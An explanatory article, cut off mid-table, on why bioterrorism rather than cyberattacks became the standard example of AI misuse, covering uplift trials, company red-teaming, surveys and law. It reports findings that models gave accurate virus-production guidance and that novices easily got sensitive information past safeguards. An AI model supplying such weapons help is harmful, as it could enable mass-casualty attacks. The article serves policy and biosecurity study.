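# Bioterrorism and cyberattacks as the standard examples of AI misuse

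## What is the dispute about the standard example of AI misuse?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system, such as hacking, fraud or weapons-making. Researchers treat harm that arises from a system's own aims or mistakes as a separate problem. Company leaders, researchers and officials who warn the public about misuse tend to use the example of a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus. Critics have questioned how likely this story is and whether it draws attention away from other dangers. Another objection is that if enough people hear the story, one of them may take it as a suggestion. Cyberattacks are the obvious replacement because they are familiar, already common and much less likely to kill millions of people.

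In the typical virus story, a man with a grievance and no training in biology asks a chatbot for help. Over weeks or months, its answers guide him through laboratory work that once required a doctorate. He releases a virus that spreads from person to person. The outbreak crosses several borders before anyone suspects an attack, and millions of people may die.

In the cyberattack example, a small gang uses an AI system to break into the networks of a hospital group or a regional power company. The systems go down, surgeons cancel operations and ambulances drive to hospitals farther away. Some patients die and the attack may cost billions of dollars, but engineers restore the systems within days or weeks.

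### Uplift, CBRN and the need for an example

The chatbot matters to the virus story only if the man would have failed without it. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine or a textbook. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all test their models for uplift, according to Transformer's early-2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that as of mid-2025, models may have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. That multiple means little without the starting likelihood, because a tiny chance would still be tiny after tripling.

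AI companies' safety rules often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the label CBRN. Some writers add an "e" for explosives. The label does not include cyberattacks. Anthropic's rules, for instance, call for stronger protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Of these weapons, biological ones were Anthropic's main concern when it said in 2025 that it could not rule out this level of ability in a new model.

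People use examples partly because the term "dual-use capability" moves few people. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, briefed officials in the building next to the West Wing of the White House. According to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), he brought a sealed container with a dozen test tubes, whose contents could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. A table of test scores would probably not have had the same effect.

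Risk analysts also need examples, because they can't estimate a risk without a specific scenario. If a trial showed that an AI system enabled an additional tenth of science graduates to carry out a difficult piece of virus work, analysts couldn't use that result to estimate the chance of an epidemic until they had specified who was attacking and how. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", meaning individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Choosing that scenario made it possible to estimate how many people have the skill, how many of them would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. Another scenario would need different estimates, so the choice of example affects what companies measure and what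 audiences remember.

### The case against the bioterrorism example

The objection to repeating the virus story can be set out in four steps.

1. One example, the lone terrorist with a virus, dominates public warnings about AI misuse.
2. People who want to do harm tend to attempt what they have heard described.
3. The worst biological attack would be far worse for humanity than the worst cyberattack.
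4. So a speaker who repeats the biological example runs a risk that a speaker who uses a cyber example does not.

No one appears to have published the argument in this form. It combines points that people have made separately, and some of those people would reject the conclusion.

The easiest step to support is that the virus story dominates. Hersman and Nelson object to the field's fixation on it, and Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, mocks the home-grown AI virus as the "usual mantra". Cyberattacks also appear in the literature. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*, from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, lists them alongside biological attacks, though this doesn't show that they are the example people usually repeat.

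The argument depends most on the step about imitation, which has the least support. The closest published argument is in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about models that anyone can download and alter. Greenblatt estimated how many people such models might kill by helping amateurs make biological weapons, and noted that the total depends heavily on how salient the idea is to potential terrorists. Greenblatt suggests that a few early incidents with heavy media coverage could grow into a "widespread bioterrorism meme", much as mass shootings have in the United States. Extending this argument from real attacks to warnings about imaginary ones requires a further assumption. Greenblatt partly makes it in a footnote, writing that the post itself might make AI bioterrorism more salient and that publishing it seemed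 worthwhile but not obviously so.

Others have acted on the same worry, which researchers call an attention hazard. CivAI, an organisation that demonstrates harmful uses of AI, showed a reporter from States Newsroom how a current model might help someone create a biological threat. It keeps that demonstration from the public to avoid inspiring anyone.

The record of past terrorist attacks is evidence against this. Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism analyst, reviewed that record in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, and found that attackers stick to guns, bombs and vehicles because these are easy to get and they work. A reader of Greenblatt's post made a similar point, noting that the security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for movie-plot terrorist attacks that would do great damage at little cost, and that nobody seems to have used any of the many ideas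 submitted. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but replied that it is hard to be confident there are too few to produce even a handful of slightly competent attempts.

*Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, concludes that even the most damaging cyberattacks would not come close to an extinction-level event, though it allows that a cyberattack might open the way to nuclear or biological weapons.

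Because of this gap, the argument needs only a very small effect. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million. If years of retelling raised the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic on that scale by one in a million, the expected harm (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up) would rise by 30 deaths a year. A cyber story might also give somebody an idea, but the same increase in the chance of an attack that kills a hundred people would add almost nothing. The one-in-a-million figure is invented. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it could be zero.

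### The case for keeping it

The opposing case has the same form.

1. The danger is already well known, to would-be attackers as well as to the public.
2. Governments and companies pay for defences only when they grasp the worst case.
3. A cyberattack is a milder example and would understate how bad misuse could get.
4. So giving up the biological example would cost protection and conceal almost nothing.

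Both sides accept that the worst biological attack would be worse than the worst cyberattack, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to talk about biological attacks more or less.

Terrorists were interested in mass killing with exotic weapons before there were chatbots or warnings about them. Bergen recounts how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and how Usama bin Ladin told a journalist in November 2001 that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons, a boast that had little basis. Both organisations had money and long-range plans, but the man in the virus story is a different sort of person. What comes to mind when he is angry may matter more than what he has vaguely heard of. A method can be public knowledge for decades before people like him try it.

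There is some evidence that vivid warnings lead to calls for defence. On June 4, 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert panel, held a public meeting called "Pandora's Prompt: AI and the Biological Threat". Its subsequent report, *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), made AI the sixteenth technology priority in the commission's national plan and urged investment in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and the testing of models. These recommendations do not commit any money. Anthropic has spent money on filters that detect and block output related to biological weapons, and Amodei puts their cost at close to 5% of the total expense of running some models. But the company's own test results prompted that spending, so it is weaker evidence that public stories lead to spending on defence.

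Fear of a worst case can also lead to the wrong response. Bergen's main example is the Iraq war. After September 11 and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks, senior American officials became preoccupied with terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction, and the United States invaded Iraq, which had no such weapons. Some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members died in the invasion and the civil war that followed. Bergen still thinks the present warnings about AI deserve attention, in part because they come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. Readers may find this reason less convincing than Bergen does, since those companies have their own interests in how the public sees AI.

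Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue on the Effective Altruism Forum that silence also does harm. Newcomers to biosecurity, they write, are told that speculating about powerful weapons might inspire terrorists or rogue states. They complain that calling something an "info hazard" ends the discussion without reasons, because the reasons might be hazardous too. They expect the discussion to move to places with no rules, where well-meaning people will spread dangerous ideas out of ignorance.

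A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a sceptical forum post about large language models, took a middle position. The commenter thought it fair that people had made strong statements about AI and biology to draw attention to a possible risk before anyone had time to study it, but wanted them to revisit those statements now that policymakers were paying attention. On this view, bioterrorism was a reasonable example to use at first but may no longer be.

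### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: which risk is largest, which example is most accurate, and which example is safest to repeat.

An epidemic caused by a lone attacker ranks high if one judges risks by their worst case or by their average over a very long period, but not if one asks what is likely to happen next year. Righetti puts the present chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with about 2,000 expected deaths annually. If AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, the estimates would rise to 1.0% and 14,000 deaths, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Even then, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, and the expected deaths all come from the rare year that has one.

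Cyberattacks represent typical misuse far more accurately than biological attacks do. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there is a "huge sample size" of successful and failed cyberattacks, compared with fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. The lone amateur may not be the best example even of biological misuse. Righetti calls the scenario "just one narrow" pathway among several, and most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Someone convinced that biology is the gravest danger could still use a state weapons programme or a disgruntled scientist as the example.

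Whether an example is safe to give depends on who hears it and what they do afterwards. This has little to do with whether the example is true, so an accurate warning can be unwise to repeat. A harmless warning can also mislead people about the danger.

Amodei's essay from January 2026 shows that the best main example can depend on whether the criterion is the size of the threat, what has happened in practice, or safety. Amodei considers biology "by far" the greatest worry, because an attack could kill millions and defence is difficult. Cyberattacks, which get a single paragraph, rank lower because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up. But cyberattacks better illustrate what AI misuse looks like in practice. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, Amodei writes, on a large scale and for state espionage, while no AI-led biological attack has.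 Cyberattacks may also be safer to write about. Amodei declines to explain how anyone would make a biological weapon, "for reasons that should be obvious", but still describes the threat of a biological attack. The essay also warns that the motives of disturbed loners can change for any reason or none. If a much-repeated story can be one of those reasons, a cyberattack would have been the safer main example.

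## How did a lone terrorist with a virus become the standard example, and does it still dominate?

The virus story reached officials and the press through a handful of briefings, hearings and company tests in 2023. In April of that year, Rocco Casagrande alarmed officials by taking his test tubes to the White House complex, according to Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*. The tubes were in a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Writers still use the scene, and the forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity* opens with it.

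The box was weaker evidence than it looked, because Casagrande is a biochemist and could judge the chatbot's answers in a way an untrained person could not. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had also already raised similar concerns in Senate testimony on March 8, before the briefing.

### The 2023 hearing and the first company tests

Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee that July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he divided the risks of AI into three periods. Privacy, bias and misinformation were already problems, and loss of human control was the most distant risk. He most wanted the senators to think about the period in between, two to three years away, in which he placed large-scale misuse in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology".

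Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to study whether chatbots could supply steps that people can't learn from Google or textbooks. The chatbots could supply some of them, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that chatbots would supply all of them within two to three years unless companies added safeguards.

Amodei's testimony warned of a wider "range of actors" who could carry out a large attack, and did not mention a lone terrorist. He added that similar misuse might be possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear fields, but he had research to present only on biology. TRT World (2023) reported that senators from both parties expressed alarm and focused on a biological attack.

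Anthropic described the research a day later in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company called biology a "test project" for a method it hoped to repeat across many subjects. Specialists first worked out what kind of information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be. They spent more than 150 hours probing the model, and Anthropic developed numerical tests of what it could do.

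Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, where Casagrande was managing director, for those 150 hours. He visited the White House in April, during the six months of testing. The two warnings that officials and senators heard that year therefore came partly from the same small group of people, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

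By autumn, top American officials were using the example. In November, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Two days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order on AI that told agencies to guard against the engineering of dangerous biological materials. A Belfer Center policy brief quotes an earlier call by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for regulation of models "that could help create novel biological agents".

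Semafor's reporter compared the mood with that of 1995, when the Oklahoma City bombing led Senator Dianne Feinstein to seek a ban on publishing bomb recipes online. Homemade bombs had already killed hundreds by then, whereas AI-assisted bioterrorism was hypothetical. The reporter also noticed that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the objections of people who study them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, said that each stage of weapons development takes different specialists with hands-on skill that a chatbot can't replicate. The blogger 1a3orn had checked the citations in one policy paper on the subject and found them unconvincing. But Casagrande told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable" at science than he had expected.

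Testing continued despite these objections. OpenAI's trial, published in early 2024, found that GPT-4 gave "at most" slight help towards creating a biological threat. Semafor reported that the company had designed the trial as a "tripwire" to show whether access to a model made creating such a threat easier. Because the trial was part of OpenAI's safety framework, biology kept a regular place in the company's work despite the reassuring result.

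### Why the attacker became a loner

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei put the lone attacker at the centre of the argument. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks few people have both. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill and discipline for anything beyond a shooting. A chatbot could coach the loner through a long process, much as technical support walks a customer through repairing a computer. The loner would then be as capable as a virologist but have none of the same reasons to hold back. Amodei expects that if enough such people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually do it.

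A few people have had both motive and ability. Amodei names Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Neither used a disease that spreads from person to person. Amodei's explanation is that even they were not capable of it, though given his profession, Ivins may have chosen not to.

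The idea is much older than chatbots. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned some 25 years earlier that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals cause mass destruction. Joy wrote that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require rare materials or large facilities.

The argument about motive and ability explains why the man in the virus story has no training. A chatbot changes what an amateur can do far more than what an expert can, so the amateur illustrates uplift most clearly, though he may not be the most likely attacker. Amodei acknowledges that the same argument would apply in any field where destruction takes rare skill. Biology comes first partly because a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise vaccines and treatment quickly and on a large scale.

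Amodei also says that the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that the people AI would help most may not want to use it for a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, would take months of patience, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since only one person has to want to kill as many people as possible, but he would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible.

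### A public letter and a private answer

On June 4, 2026, a group of AI executives, scientists and former officials sent Congress a letter asking it to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, verify customers' identities and keep records. The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 AI and national security leaders among them. Several companies that make synthetic DNA also signed.

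The letter, which appears in full in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), makes cautious claims about AI. Its signatories see a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode". Amodei was among them, but they call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed", although the two to three years of his 2023 forecast were nearly over. They add that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, which may be why Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign alongside the executives.

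The message became less cautious as other people repeated it. According to the headline in Fortune, the executives had warned that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", which goes well beyond what they wrote. The article itself, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), was more careful and cited a study in which biological agents accounted for 0.02% of all historical terrorist attacks. Later that month, Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the sentence about eroding barriers in a letter to the White House science office.

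The letter is some evidence for the view that the biological example leads to protection, because it ties the fear to a specific and fairly cheap defence. But the proposal was already old when AI gave it new urgency and some famous supporters. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a screening bill in February, and DNA makers had formed a group in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards.

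A month after the letter, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that its journalists privately ask almost all the AI leaders they meet which AI risk worries them most. Almost all of them name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. This is the most direct evidence that the example still dominates among the people who build AI, but it is hard to check because Axios gave no names and no count. Axios also asked about their worst fear, which may differ from the misuse they think most likely. Axios itself described the scenario as plausible but not likely.

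The attacker in Axios's version is either someone working for a state or an individual with ample resources, while the one in Amodei's essay is a loner. The June letter mentions only "bad actors". AI leaders seem to agree much more about the pathogen than about who would release it, so a speaker could drop the lone amateur from the story and keep the danger that worries AI leaders.

Meanwhile, cyberattacks became a more prominent concern. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a second essay from 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown the risks to cybersecurity to be very real, and that biological risks "may soon follow". By September, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) was reporting an AI safety expert's warning of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio". In 2023 Amodei had described biological misuse at length and mentioned cyber misuse as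 a similar possibility. Three years later, the cyber danger was familiar enough that people used it to explain the biological danger.

### Why biology won

The obvious explanation is scale. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic argued that a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike weapons with more local effects. Its other reason for concern was that laboratory materials and equipment have become cheaper and easier to get, so lack of knowledge is now a larger share of what stands in an attacker's way. A chatbot can provide knowledge, but it can't provide the materials for a nuclear bomb, which could also kill enormous numbers of people.

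The story is also easy to tell because it has one villain, one tool and one result, and in 2023 every listener had just lived through a pandemic. Casagrande could put his evidence on a table, while a comparable demonstration of a cyberattack would have needed a screen and a lot of explanation. The officials watching it would also have known that such attacks happen every day.

The biological example also had specialists ready to take it up. In November 2023 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security met with companies, officials and campaign groups to discuss how to govern AI in biology, and published the results as *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023). Former White House biosecurity officials later signed the DNA letter. Having specialists can't be the whole explanation, because cybersecurity has far more of them. The difference may be that biosecurity specialists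 are used to planning for a rare disaster, which is what the AI companies were asking about, while most security engineers deal with attacks that are already under way.

The virus example also suits company testing, because a company can measure whether its chatbot provides knowledge that only specialists have. Virologists can write the problems and grade the answers, and researchers can compare people who have the chatbot with people who have only the internet. Anthropic also pointed out in 2023 that governments are familiar with national security and that many experts already work in the field. Once the first tests existed, the companies had findings about biology to show to senators and journalists, who then asked more about biology, so the example could become standard without anyone deciding that it should.

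Semafor noted in 2023 that people kept citing the example as a reason for caution about open-source AI, and Axios made the same connection in 2026. Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit if governments restricted open ones, so they have a commercial reason to keep mentioning the danger, though that doesn't make it less real.

### How experts rank the danger

Surveys of experts should show whether the fear that Axios heard in private extends beyond company leaders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this question without answering it. It reports a three-round survey of 272 specialists on 24 AI risks, conducted in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

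Experts rated the severity of the risks they knew about on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), looking five years ahead. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These five risks came out on top if companies and governments carry on as they are:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
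| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are almost identical, so their order means little. The larger problem is that the study can't rank biological attacks against cyberattacks, because it puts both in one category, along with chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons. An expert thinking of a pandemic and one thinking of a ruined banking system would have scored the same category. Because the threshold for a catastrophe could be financial, a cyberattack that killed nobody could count as one. The category of dangerous capabilities has the same problem, since it covers both weapons development and hacking, and Saeri and colleagues note that AI help with a biological weapon could plausibly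 belong in either category.

Axios nonetheless presented it as support for the pathogen fear. It reported a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from weapons if governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions. It called the second category "AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities", although the category also includes cyberattacks. Environmental harm from AI also scored 12% under the same assumptions, so these figures don't single out pathogens as a threat.

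Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with precautions. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one case required 800 million deaths.

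A simpler question in the same study gives a better idea of how far one fear dominates. It asked the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8%, ahead of power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. But nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out, even though the category covers every kind of weapon and hacking. The near-unanimity that Axios found among AI leaders does not extend to this wider group. They were all specialists, so their answers don't show what the public thinks of first.

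### What companies and lawmakers name

Formal rules on AI misuse cover other dangers besides a terrorist with a virus. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which are their published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond to them. The frameworks tend to concentrate on categories the companies chose in advance, such as cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. In 2025 Anthropic called it "striking" that every framework from a leading AI company mentions biological risk, though this is less striking if the companies were all working from the same short list of examples.

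The lists now have legal weight. Developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, names the same four. California also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

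Amodei's second essay proposes another list of four risks for mandatory testing in the United States: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. This list omits chemical and nuclear weapons but keeps biological weapons and cyberattacks.

*California SB 53* (2025) treats the two kinds of misuse unequally. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is low compared with the harm from a pandemic, and a bad cyberattack on hospitals could meet it. But the incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, or meet one of two other conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises these as the model carrying out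 a cyberattack or other crime "without meaningful human intervention" and the model escaping the control of its developer or user.

So the definition clearly covers a chatbot that coaches a man through making a virus, but it may not cover one that coaches a gang through breaking into a hospital network, because people are doing the breaking in. For weapons, the legislators had in mind a human wrongdoer helped by an AI, as in the virus story, while for cyberattacks they pictured a machine acting largely by itself.

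Company safeguards have been similarly uneven. When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections in 2025, the restrictions on what users could get from the model narrowly targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company was also spending considerable sums on researching cyber risks and tracking fraud and malware among its users, but those dangers did not trigger the new restrictions.

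## How well does the evidence support the bioterrorism scenario, compared with cyber misuse?

Terrorists have carried out few biological attacks, and none has started an epidemic. Figures that Righetti cites put the death toll from 1970 to 2019 at nine. The deadliest attack on record, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five of those people. The suspect was the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, so that attack was probably the work of a specialist.

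Attempts at bioterrorism are more common than deaths from it. One database records 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent, 10 of which succeeded. The true success rate is probably lower, because failed attempts are harder to notice. Someone who obtains an agent must also do much more before they can kill anyone with it.

Unlike the man in the virus story, the cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists. It spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. It tried several times to make biological weapons, then gave up and turned to nerve gas. Production seems to have failed partly because the equipment was not sterile, and the cult's attempts to spray what it made also failed. By comparison, al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

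Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make effective biological weapons, so sceptics can fairly ask how a lone attacker would succeed. But Aum's members lacked practical know-how, which a chatbot might supply. Some specialists think the cult might have pursued a virus if it had had access to modern biology.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation, because a contagious disease also suits few of the aims terrorists have had. Most want attention for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination brings it sooner and with less work. An epidemic would also reach the attackers' own side, and both al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. The most likely exceptions are people whose goal is mass death, such as members of some doomsday cults. People acting alone may also be exceptions, since they may have fewer friends to protect.

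Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics early, builds on those exceptions in the 2023 post *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*. Kaufman argues that future attackers may have different goals from past ones. As attacks take less skill and money, they come within reach of people who want to kill everyone. Past attacks reveal little about such people, because they have never had the means. This is a good reason not to treat nine deaths in fifty years as a forecast, but neither the argument nor the historical record shows whether many such people exist.

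### What the uplift trials found

Early studies of uplift tested whether chatbots could help people plan an attack on paper. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed four of them:

- Small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers saw potential for uplift, but had no comparison group using only the internet.
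- RAND assigned 45 people at random to plan with a chatbot and the internet or with the internet alone. The chatbot teams' plans did not score significantly higher.
- OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and also found no statistically significant uplift.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not fully report the method or whether the result was statistically significant.

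Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all of these except the student study, so they are less independent of one another than they appear. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biology, and that getting information is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker would still have to get materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, and none of the four studies tested those steps. Several of the co-authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that stricter rules would affect.

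A year later, RAND published a paper taking the opposite view, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Many sceptics argue that making biological weapons requires "tacit knowledge", meaning skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. Brent and McKelvey argue that this barrier is weaker than safety testers assume. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons.

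The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they apply different tests. Brent and McKelvey judged whether chatbots' instructions were correct, while Peppin and colleagues wanted evidence that instructions change what people can do. Someone could get perfect instructions from a chatbot and still fail in the lab. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can master difficult chemistry, but making an explosive is different from making a virus. The case is also known because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how often others fail.

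Two later trials tested the instructions and the lab work separately. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on problems they solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. These effects are large, but the tasks involved no lab work.

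The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. By then, according to the AI testing group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They were given goals but no instructions, and the chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

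Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The chatbots did help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. This difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The chatbot group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that chatbots made success less likely.

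The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Some of the barrier therefore seems to be people's difficulty in using chatbots well, which could shrink as models become easier to use.

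Forecasters had expected a much bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They predicted that 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the chatbots would help, which is a reason for caution about risk estimates based on similar judgements.

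The trial is weaker evidence against uplift than its headline result suggests. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it used are also old by now. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### What the trials can show about a determined attacker

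The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, hide from anyone or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they could work only four hours a day, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks.

The trial's two-month time limit may matter most. Answers to a survey that Righetti used implied that 85% of successful attempts by science graduates would come from people who kept trying for at least six months. Few attackers are that patient, but those few account for most of the danger, and a short trial of paid volunteers provides little evidence about them. It provides more evidence about impulsive amateurs, for whom a chatbot from mid-2025 would probably not have been enough.

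Neither of the 2026 trials measured how much chatbots add to the abilities of trained biologists. The most recent evidence about this group comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The company says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and has restricted what they will do in biology. This does not prove that the current models are dangerous, but the main reassuring results apply to systems that have since been replaced.

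### From a trial result to a number of deaths

Even a clear trial result would not establish the chance of an epidemic. Righetti, also a senior author of the laboratory trial, made the estimate for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. The estimate is the product of six numbers. The table shows the first four for three groups of people. Figures in brackets apply to the scenario with AI coaching and no added safeguards.

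| Step | Biologists with a PhD | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% (40%) | 1% (11%) | 0.1% (1%) |
| Share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Yearly attempts per million of the people who remain | 0.3 | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.01 (0.02) |

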